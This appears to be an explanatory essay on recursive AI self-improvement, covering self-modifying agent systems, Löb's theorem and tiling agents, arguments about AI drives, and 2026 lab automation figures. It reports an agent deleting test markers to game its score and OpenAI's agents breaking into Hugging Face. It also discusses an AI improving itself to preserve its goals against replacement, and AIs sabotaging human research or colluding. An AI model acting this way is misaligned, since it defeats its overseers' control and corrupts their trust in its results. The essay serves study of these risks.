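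Another agent got a perfect 2.0 after two modifications without fixing the problem. It had deleted the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the test had nothing to detect. The agents could not see the code that checked for the markers, and Zhang and colleagues write that cheating was more common when agents could see it.

Eurisko's credit-taking heuristic was the same kind of failure, about 40 years earlier. In both cases people noticed the problem because they could read the changes. Sakana AI says the archive made this easy because it records every modification, but that researchers also need ways to prevent the cheating. Reading every change would be harder if a system made a billion of them.

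The main experiment also carried a risk, because o1 saw SWE-bench's hidden tests when it suggested improvements and could have put the answers into the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, a gain that memorised SWE-bench answers would not explain.

### AlphaEvolve

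Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, improves other programs but does not change its own code. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes another program that scores the results. Google's Gemini models propose changes, and the best-scoring versions become the starting point for further changes.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. The saving grows when the entries are themselves matrices. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the new method takes 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's, a reduction of about 10%. Finding such methods is well suited to AlphaEvolve because a computer can check them by simple algebra.

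The gains on Google's own systems are closer to self-improvement. According to Google DeepMind, a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models, also made an important matrix operation in the training of later Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

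AlphaEvolve made this operation 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. That saves a lot of money at this scale, but halving the training time would take 69 such gains in a row. The operation must have taken up about a twentieth of the training time for the saving to be 1%, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%. For larger savings, AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding other things to improve.

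*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve keeps its search procedure fixed. People also choose the problems and write the scoring programs, which is often the hardest part. An engineer who can score a schedule by the computing capacity it wastes may not know how to score a research plan.

### Improving the part that improves

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes testing for recursion by asking whether a change that the system keeps also alters how it makes the next one. Many systems that researchers now call recursively self-improving meet this standard only partly. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) observes that in work on software agents, "recursive self-improvement" now covers loops that improve something outside the model while the model stays unchanged.

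Several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine change how it searches. As *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, so an agent with a mediocre score can still be a good parent if they do well. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but only in controlled stages, so that the standard doesn't shift constantly.

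AIDE² has a fixed agent rewrite the code of a second agent, which does machine-learning research. It keeps a change only if the second agent then does better on private tasks. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), AIDE² accepted seven improvements, which also helped on four benchmarks not used in the search. This is good evidence of real progress, but the agent doing the rewriting never improves.

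The best evidence for recursion comes from Hyperagents, a 2026 system by some of the researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine. It combines an agent that does tasks with a *meta agent* that modifies it, and the meta agent can also rewrite its own code. To test whether the meta agent had become better at making improvements, the researchers stopped it from changing further and had it improve agents on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. It raised their score by 0.630, while the original meta agent achieved no improvement.

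The skill at making improvements carried over to a task it was not developed on, so this result shows directly what the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison could show only indirectly. But the gain is still in the scaffold, and people chose the tasks and the tests.

### Programs that change their own weights

Changing the weights could raise V*(W), the limit on what any scaffold can achieve. In SEAL, a 2025 system, a language model writes its own training examples and chooses some of the training settings, and ordinary gradient descent then changes the weights. But SEAL discards the new weights after each episode, so they don't help with the next. In MASS, a 2026 system, the model evaluates its own work, and training on the results produces a small adjustment that is kept as part of the model.

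In SELFWRITE, a system described in *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a language model with 27 billion weights writes a program that changes those weights directly, without gradient descent. In each generation, the model answers each of 500 mathematics problems four times. It can then read its answers and reasoning and examine the activity inside its network.

One typical edit compares the average activity of a layer on problems the model got wrong with the average on problems it got right. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction d. The program then changes the weights so that the layer's output y becomes

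y − α(d · y)d,

which weakens the part of the output that points in the direction d. If y is (4, 3), d is (1, 0) and α is 0.5, the output becomes (2, 3). The hope is that d has something to do with the mistakes.

Eight separate sessions each produce one edit, and SELFWRITE tests all eight on another 500 problems that the model never sees. The edit with the largest gain becomes permanent, and the edited model writes the next edits. Over five generations, accuracy on these problems rose by 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 percentage points, from 73.95% to 76.45%. Accuracy also rose from 76.30% to 77.75% on a third set of 500 problems not used in the selection.

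The third set provides the real evidence. Even if all eight edits were useless and each was equally likely to raise or lower the score by luck, there would be a 99.6% chance that at least one raised it. The gain of 1.45 points on the third set is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. Zhang and Li report no margin of error for this gain and make no comparison with random edits of the same size.

They also don't report a run in which the original model wrote all five generations of edits, so it isn't clear that the edited model became a better editor. A slight improvement in mathematics probably wouldn't make much difference to that skill. People supplied the problems, the answers, the tools for examining the network and a cap on the size of each edit. They also suggested, in the model's instructions, comparing right and wrong answers. Still, the model changed its own weights without a training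 algorithm to compute the changes, and those changes probably helped a little.

### Yampolskiy's limits and the results so far

Yampolskiy's *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015) called recursive self-improvement a purely theoretical concept with no working examples. By his definition, a system must be able to replace its original algorithm with a fundamentally different one, several times, and get better at designing its successors each time. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that no deployed system has convincingly done this. Hyperagents does, to some extent, get better at designing its successors, but a better scaffold around the same language model is hardly a fundamentally different algorithm.

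Yampolskiy expected gains to shrink quickly once a system had found the easy improvements. SELFWRITE's gains fit this prediction fairly well, and so does the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent made all the edits. The full version was still improving late in its run, and Zhang and colleagues don't know how much longer it would have kept improving.

He also suspected that a system might have to get worse for a while before it could get better. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results support this, since two ancestors of its best agent scored lower than their own parents. Always building on the current best agent would have excluded both, and a version that did so scored about ten points lower. A temporary loss of ability could be serious for an AGI in use, so its operators would presumably want it to experiment on copies.

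He also asks whether some of the code must never change, such as the part that contains the goals or checks the results. Researchers have always protected some of it. Lenat did so after a heuristic exploited Eurisko's ratings. The Darwin Gödel Machine deleted markers that its developers had told it to keep but had not protected. These cases suggest that a self-modifying system needs a test it cannot edit. So far people have always supplied that test, though the cases don't show that people have to run it.

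In a companion paper, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015), Yampolskiy discusses a proof by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney about programs that improve themselves. If such a program makes no random choices and receives no outside input, its first version determines all later ones. Anyone could therefore describe version n by giving the first version and the number n. Writing n takes about log₂ n bits, so after a billion self-modifications the program contains only about 30 bits of information that the original did not, apart from a small constant.

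Mahoney's proof limits what a closed system can know about the outside world, not how well it can work out the consequences of what it already knows. It therefore doesn't rule out an AI that becomes brilliant by rewriting itself a billion times. Information in this sense is different from ability. The rules of Go and a learning program take up very little space, but AlphaGo Zero used them to reach superhuman play through an enormous amount of calculation.

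The programs that improved most relied on information from outside themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine learned from the results of thousands of programming tasks, and its language models had already been trained on much of what people have written. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite experiments in which language models revising their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to correct their mistakes and sometimes made their answers worse. An AGI too capable for any test people could write would need another source of feedback, such as its own experiments, and would have to wait for the results.

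## Whether an AI could trust an improved version of itself

The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine could let it make bad changes because they tested each new agent, and a failure wasted only some computing time. But an AI that damages its own goals may not get to try again, because the changed version may not want to undo the change. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore looked for a way an AI could have good grounds to trust its successor *before* building it. The commenter offered the argument from imperfect software in a discussion of their draft paper, to explain why an AI would need to modify itself at all.

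Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study an idealised agent that acts only on proofs. Yudkowsky admits in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that no realistic AI would work this way, but he compares the idealisation to a method for playing perfect chess with infinite computing power. Such a method would not have produced a usable program, but anyone who couldn't describe it would be too confused about chess to write a working program.

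### Löb's theorem

Suppose agent A runs a power station and takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. It writes its proofs in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A has designed a faster successor, B, which also acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. Building B is an action, so A must first prove in T that building B is safe.

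A can't do this by checking B's future actions one at a time. If it could foresee them all, it would hardly need B. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle: an agent has to be able to trust a successor whose decisions it cannot predict. The obvious argument is more general:

1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action B takes will be safe.

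A can establish step 1 by examining B's code. But it also has to prove step 2 within T, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. If □P stands for "T proves P", the theorem is:

If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. If T could prove step 2, it could prove this for the statement "0 = 1". It would then also prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. Likewise, A can rely on B's proof that opening valve 7 tomorrow is safe only if A can prove this without B.

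The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then P." Gödel showed how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. Assume that T proves □P → P. The following reasoning can then take place inside T:

- If T proves L, it proves □L → P, because that is what L means.
- If T proves L, it also proves □L, because T can reproduce the step-by-step check of any proof.
- So if T proves L, it proves P, and by the assumption P is then true.

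The last line amounts to "if T proves L, then P", which is L itself, so T has proved L. T therefore also proves □L, and from L and □L it derives P.

T may be completely reliable and B completely safe even though A can't prove this by the obvious route.

### Ways around the obstacle

An agent can avoid the problem by giving its successor a slightly weaker mathematical system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can prove that T₉₉ is reliable and approve a successor that uses it. But the hundredth successor uses T₀ and cannot approve a successor that also uses T₀. An agent that expected a billion changes could start a billion levels up, though it would be odd if agents had to use weaker mathematics as they became more capable.

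Another method in the paper, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same system. The system includes a number κ whose value is not specified. When a successor proves something about κ, its predecessor may conclude that it holds for κ − 1. In effect, κ is the number of further successors an agent can trust. Since no agent knows the value of κ, none ever has to stop trusting successors. However, an agent always gets a slightly weaker conclusion from a proof than its successor does.

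A simpler approach would let the agent approve, without proof, any successor that follows the same rule in the same logical system. This would work for near-copies, but the agent could never improve its logic and would have no way to judge a design its programmers had not foreseen.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But these agents have a different problem, because new evidence can always lower a probability, whereas adding axioms can't undo a proof. This matters for a design in which one part of the agent suggests actions using any method and another part approves only those it can prove safe. If the second part relied on probabilities, the first could get a bad action approved by presenting the one argument for it and leaving out three against it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had only a very crude extension of their method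 to probabilities. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists later attempts, including *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if it wouldn't change that self given the chance. Agents that follow ordinary decision theories can fail to meet this definition. Suppose a being that predicts people perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore rewrite itself to pay on heads,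 if it could.

*Updateless* decision theory removes the conflict. An updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to beforehand. In one version, it chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. Demski and colleagues assume that only the agent's outward behaviour, not how it thinks, affects how well it does. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan then produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never has a positive reason to modify itself. They don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that has decided everything in advance has no later decisions to trust.

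A version that chooses one action at a time is more realistic, but it can settle for a worse outcome. Suppose the agent presses a button twice and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press is red with probability q, its expected payoff is 10(1 − q) dollars for green and 5q dollars for red. When q is more than two thirds, it therefore presses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10. To prove that such an agent trusts itself, Demski and colleagues had to assume that it never meets traps of this kind, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

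They then try a narrower assumption about how well the agent expects its later self to choose. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned notes that extends this work, the agent can be somewhat wrong about its later choices, and the error carries over to the result without growing. But the error still has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns.

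All of these agents find the best option however much calculation it takes, so they have nothing to gain from thinking faster or better. The commenter's AGI is assumed to be imperfect, and it would have to trust a successor that reasons better than it does. So far, the proofs offer little help with that case.

### A billion changes

If each change independently preserves a system's goals with probability 1 − p, then N changes all preserve them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ.

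| Risk per change (p) | 73 changes | 1 million changes | 1 billion changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 93% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 37% | practically 0 |
| One in a billion | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

The table includes a column for 73 changes because 73 gains of 10% are enough to multiply ability by a thousand. For a 99% chance that a billion changes all succeed, the risk of failure per change would have to be about one in 100 billion.

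Testing can't establish a risk that low. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, testers would need about three billion trials without a failure, and those trials would cover only one change.

Proofs appeal to Yudkowsky because their errors are not independent. Suppose an AI makes a billion changes to itself, each with a valid proof from the same axioms, and there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false. Then there is a 99% chance that all the changes are safe. If each change carried its own 1% risk instead, something would almost certainly go wrong within 500 changes.

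This advantage lasts only as long as the assumptions stay the same. Two of the faults in the verified seL4 kernel were in operations that its developers had assumed to be correct. A system that redesigns itself for new hardware or a new task will need new assumptions, and each brings back some independent risk. Yudkowsky claims only that something like proof may suit certain changes, at some stages of development, inside the predictable environment of a computer chip.

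### Are the risks independent?

Several people in the LessWrong discussion doubted that the risks would simply pile up. One pointed out that the risk could fall with each change. If it is 1% for the first change, 0.1% for the second, 0.01% for the third and so on, the total never reaches 2%.

The risk has to fall quickly, though. If the nth change carries a risk of 1% divided by n, the chance of at least one failure reaches about 19% after a billion changes and keeps rising towards certainty. Another participant asked why the risk should fall at all without a great deal of outside help. A smarter system might be better at checking its work, but it would probably also make more complicated changes.

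A machine learning researcher suggested using an idea from the theory of *martingales*, random processes whose expected next value equals their present value. A score X between 0 and 1 measures how healthy the AI is, where 0 means an irreversible catastrophe. Because X can't exceed 1, the probability of avoiding catastrophe is at least the expected score. If no change lowers the expected score, an AI that starts at 0.9 therefore has at least a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, no matter how many changes it makes.

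The condition is strict. If X is 0.9 and a change has a 1% chance of sending it to 0, X has to rise to at least 0.909 when the change succeeds to keep the average from falling. After ten such changes X is above 0.99, and an eleventh would have to raise it above its maximum of 1. So the risks have to shrink here too. One participant objected that the proposal only restates the problem, and Yudkowsky didn't see where the statistical guarantees would come from once the AI met new circumstances. The researcher replied that a restatement can still suggest a method, such as taking a risk only when the AI expects to learn enough from it to reduce later risks.

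The calculation also assumes that every failure is permanent. If operators could catch and reverse 99.9% of bad changes, a risk of one in a million would fall to one in a billion. Goals might also shift gradually instead of failing suddenly. If each change moved them a tiny amount in a random direction, most of the movements would cancel out, and the typical distance after a billion changes would be about 32,000 times that amount. If every change moved them in the same direction, the distance would be a billion times that amount.

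### Humans manage without

The figure of a billion began as a safety standard. A defender of the paper wrote that the aim was for an AI to be *able* to make a billion changes in a row without an independent risk from each. An engineer might similarly design a bridge for far more lorries than will ever cross it. The reader who objected that humans don't need billions of self-modifications treated the figure as an estimate of how many an AI would make.

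The human example is a good objection to the estimate. People do science and run power stations without editing their brains. They do learn constantly, and their goals change a good deal between the ages of ten and forty, usually without disaster. But no person is much more powerful than everyone else combined, so others can usually restrain someone whose goals go badly wrong. An AI far beyond human ability might have nobody to restrain it, so the same amount of change in its goals could do much more harm.

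The reader also doubted that research on idealised agents would be useful. He expected the first AGI to have many specialised modules, like a human mind, and no mathematically defined goal. He thought there were too many possible designs to study one in advance, and that experiments would narrow them down, just as early bridge builders who found a material too weak could rule out every design that used it. Yudkowsky replied that ideas from one design often carry over to others. The reader's prediction about the kind of system has been closer to the truth so far, since language models don't act on proofs or on an explicit formula for their goals. That makes the 2013 method harder to apply to them, but the arithmetic of repeated risks applies to any system that changes itself.

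### Omohundro's drive to self-improve

An AI that needs improvement won't necessarily pursue it, but Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that almost all AI systems would have a drive to improve themselves, because an improvement helps with every later task. He defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

Suppose a robot's only goal is to win at chess, and it wins 100 games a day. If it spends ten days making itself 10% faster, it gives up 1,000 wins but then wins ten more games a day, so it is ahead after another 100 days. The same reasoning applies to almost any long-term goal, even when people could still have made the improvement themselves, so Omohundro doesn't need the commenter's premise that people have fallen too far behind.

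Omohundro also warns that many changes would be bad from the system's own point of view. A slight change to its goals would harm everything it does afterwards, so he expects such a system to study itself carefully and protect its goals. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) allows for a few exceptions, such as a system in a conflict that gives itself a desire for revenge to make its threats credible.

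He also doubts that designers could prevent self-improvement. A system that couldn't edit its own code could build another agent to do it, or write a new layer of software on top of the old one. This seems right for a system that already has the drive and ability to improve itself. It is much less clear for one that carries out a single request and stops, since it gains nothing from being better later.

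A self-improving system could accept a risk to its goals that its owners would find appalling. Suppose it values outcomes in proportion to its ability and assigns no value to outcomes in which it loses its goals. It would then accept a change that offers a 10% gain in ability and a 1% risk of losing its goals, because 0.99 × 1.1 is about 1.09. After 73 such changes, its goals would have only a 48% chance of having survived. But if they did survive, its ability would be about a thousand times greater, so the expected value would still be about 500 times that of making no changes.

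### Salib's reply

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes that an AI would be driven to improve itself. He takes the usual reasons why people should fear a smarter AI and applies them to an AI considering building one. Words such as "fear" are shorthand here for how a goal-seeking system would act. The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion earlier, but his model assumed that an AI could improve itself only by building narrower systems that specialise in gaining power. Salib drops that assumption and defends three claims.

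He first argues that an improved AI would threaten the original. High ability is compatible with any goal, a capable system will seek resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal is, and nobody knows how to give it exactly the goal they intend. If an AI that makes paper clips built a stronger system to collect steel, the new system might take apart the machines the first one runs on.

Salib next claims that an AI able to improve itself will probably recognise this danger before it can solve it. He compares three abilities: seeing the risk, improving AI, and *aligning* an improved AI, which means ensuring it has its creator's goals. Most people can follow the argument about risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI systems acquire these abilities in the same order, one that can improve itself will choose to wait. Salib therefore predicts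 that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems have any influence over it. People would then have a chance to solve alignment before the AIs do.

Finally, he thinks AI systems could hold one another to this choice, partly because there would be very few of them at first. They might show each other their code or predict what an exact copy of themselves would do.

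The claim about recognising danger is weaker than it looks, because one can recognise a risk and still take it. People at AI companies understand the argument about risk and build stronger systems anyway. The system in the previous calculation also understood the risk, but went ahead because the expected gain was larger.

### Copying the goals

An obvious reply to Salib is that an AI could copy its goals into its successor, and he considers several ways of doing this. If the original's goal is to maximise the paper clips that *it* makes, an exact copy gives the successor a reason to maximise its own output, and the two become rivals. They might instead share a single measure of success, but a trained system doesn't necessarily pursue the measure that its developers used in training. If they reward a system for making paper clips, it may learn to value bending metal. An improved version may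 learn to value casting metal instead, and each would then regard the other's work as a waste of steel.

Researchers observed this kind of mistake in an experiment where they rewarded an AI only for opening chests, which required keys. There were always more chests than keys in training, so the AI learned to collect every key. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

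Salib's argument is strongest for a successor that comes from new training. The original AI's goals are spread across billions of weights, and it can't copy the relevant ones if it can't find them. It could compare its own choices with the successor's in a million test cases, which a person could never do. But even if they agreed in every case, the failure rate could still be about three in a million, and the successor might behave differently in situations the tests didn't cover.

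Other improvements don't change the weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote only the scaffold around a fixed language model. A system could also run more copies of itself or use faster hardware. Salib answers that groups often behave in ways none of their members want, that a much faster mind might develop new priorities, and that building better hardware could require a chip factory, which people would notice. These risks are real but smaller than the risk of training a new mind, and a system could rent extra computers without building a factory.

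He also suspects that even exact copies would compete, because training normally rewards a system only for what it does itself. But his own point about mistaken goals counts against this. In training, "paper clips that I make" and "paper clips that get made" are usually the same paper clips, so a system could learn to value either. If it learned the second, its copies would be allies.

So it may be easier for an AI to preserve its own goals than for people to give an AI their goals. The AI could improve itself in small steps, keep most of itself unchanged and compare each version with the last. Salib's prediction of a long pause depends on the two problems being about equally hard.

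### Rivals and orders

Competition could push an AI to improve itself even if it would rather not. Salib accepts that this happens among people but suggests that AI development may be less like an arms race than a *stag hunt*, in which everyone prefers to hold back as long as everyone else does. Each AI would then mainly need assurance that the others were holding back, and systems that could read each other's code would have that assurance. However, his case for fearing a successor rests on the fact that nobody can read a system's goals from its weights, and he acknowledges that making code comprehensible to another AI may be hard. An AI could predict what an exact copy of itself would do without reading the copy's code, but rival companies don't run copies of the same system.

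An AI also has to consider what happens if it refuses to improve itself. Suppose its owners will replace it next year in any case. Suppose also that a successor it designs would have a 30% chance of keeping the AI's goals, and one that people design would have a 5% chance. Self-improvement would then be the AI's best chance of preserving its goals.

Salib answers that AI systems might also stop people from improving AI, by corrupting research data, adding bugs or damaging equipment. He presents this as a way AI could save people from themselves. But relying on it would be unsafe, because it would mean that laboratories had lost control of systems that were secretly sabotaging them.

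The more ordinary possibility is that people order AI to make the improvements. Salib accepts that people could push AI past human level without any AI wanting it, in which case the plateau he predicts would never arrive. Developers also choose which systems to keep, so if one model declines to work on its successor and another does the work, they will use the second and probably retrain the first. They could even use narrow tools that aren't aware of their own situation. Salib considers such tools a serious danger, but he doesn't count what they do as self-improvement, because they have no goals of their own to protect.

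## The AI laboratories in 2026: who improves the models

Salib accepted that people could order an AI to work on its successor even if the AI did not want to. AI companies now do this every day. Their models write much of the code for the next generation and run many of the experiments, while people choose the goals and decide which results to use. If the argument from imperfect software is right, people will eventually stop being useful in this work. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how they divide the work between people and models.

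Both companies measured the usefulness of their own tools, which they also sell. Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several other organisations and give them about as much access as its own employees have.

### Who writes the code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase by May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding tool Claude Code.

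The 80% is a share of lines of code, and it may be slightly too low because Anthropic's method of attributing lines misses some that Claude wrote. Other automatic tools wrote part of the remaining 20%. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

But the number of lines somebody writes is a poor measure of how much they contributed. Suppose an engineer spends a morning working out what is wrong with a program. Claude then writes 1,000 lines in ten minutes, and the engineer corrects 20 of them. Claude has written 98% of the new code, but it would have had nothing to write if the engineer hadn't found the problem.

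The typical Anthropic engineer also produces far more code, merging eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error to a thousandth of its previous rate. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. No company would have given an engineer four years for the job, so Anthropic did not save four years of work.

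Claude's code has also improved. On the most open-ended programming tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own, though not all agree.

Claude also reviews every proposed change before it becomes part of the codebase. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it found about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on the company's website.

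### Running experiments and choosing the next one

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives a program that trains a small AI system and has to make the program run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

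The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times as fast. There is much less to gain from code that engineers have tuned for years. AlphaEvolve, for instance, cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by only 1%. Anthropic therefore recommends using the test to compare models with one another and with people. Mythos Preview does far better on it than a skilled person.

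In the test, as in Fishtest, people have fixed the goal and a computer can score every attempt. Research usually also involves deciding what to try, which is harder to score. Anthropic's automated researchers designed every experiment in their work on weak supervisors, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule.

To measure judgement more directly, Anthropic searched records of its researchers' work with Claude from January to March 2026. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

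The human side of this comparison consists entirely of mistakes, so a score above 50% doesn't make the model a better researcher. Anthropic also tried 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Together these figures give a rough idea of how often people would have to be wrong for the model to be the better guide overall. If a fraction *p* of decisions are bad ones, the model wins more than half of all comparisons when

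0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) > 0.5,

which requires *p* to be above 68%. Researchers presumably do better than that. But a researcher who already suspects that a session has gone wrong could get useful advice from the model, and that is often when people ask for advice.

### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the whole task alone. At AL3 the AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says the AI "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

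According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the figure for March as 1%, so nearly all of the rise took place in five months. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which means people were still closely directing Claude in most of it. None of the work had reached AL5, where an AI would, on its own, notice a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

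"Leads" therefore means less here than in ordinary use. Someone who leads a research project normally decides what the project is for. At AL4, a researcher might ask Claude to find and fix what is slowing a training run, then review Claude's work. Claude chooses the method, but the researcher has already decided that slow training is the problem to solve.

Anthropic calculated the index from internal records such as Slack messages. They are good evidence of who did which task but weaker evidence of how much each task mattered, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work and be responsible for much more or less than a quarter of the progress.

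### OpenAI's research intern

In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, the company had met this goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

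The system still needs a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort its researchers' requests by how long they would take a person and to judge whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Longer tasks give people more occasions to intervene. Suppose that half of six-hour tasks need no help, and that a three-day task is like four of them in a row. If each part needs help independently of the others, only one three-day task in 16 would succeed without help. Needing help this often is compatible with OpenAI's definition, which includes the words "under human direction", but it would make the intern less independent than "a few days" might suggest.

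An outside test makes models look more capable of working alone. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, measured in a skilled person's working time, before a model fails half the time. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 could manage about four minutes in March 2024, and that METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. The two sets of figures are hard to compare directly because they concern different models and METR counts successes rather than interventions. METR's tasks also have to be clear enough to score, whereas a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week or turn out halfway through to be the wrong one.

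OpenAI's other figures show how much its researchers now rely on agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day on them, at the prices customers pay. Across the research staff, agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour of human work. Researchers were each running more experiments on average than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a lot. One of the teams that held regular sessions to help colleagues with failing experiments has ended them because so few people came.

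High-level planning is the main exception. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into the phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. All kinds of use grew between January and August, but planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. A plan takes far less text than the program that carries it out, so that fraction doesn't show how much agents influence planning. However, OpenAI states that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

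In July 2026, after discovering that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra model, and over the next week the computing power used for training experiments on models of that class fell by another 59%. Researchers quickly put the computers to other uses, and increased computing for other models made up for about 85% of the fall. People can still stop work on a particular model, but doing so may barely reduce the total amount of research.

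### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

When it released Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic said that AI had fallen "well short" of a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. It added that the speed-up was mostly in engineering, not in research judgement. This may seem hard to reconcile with engineers producing eight times as much code.

Thomas Kwa of METR examined what the eightfold increase implies. In a post that gives his own opinion, and with which some of his colleagues disagree, Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In the simplest model, a researcher's output is

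code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Each additional line adds less than the last, because the researcher has no extra time to think about what the code is for.

The simple model assumes an *elasticity of substitution* of 1. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. It is zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are no use without right ones, and infinite for identical nails from two brands. Kwa also tried other values, and the answer hardly changed. The gain is 2.75 times with an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.91 times with 2.

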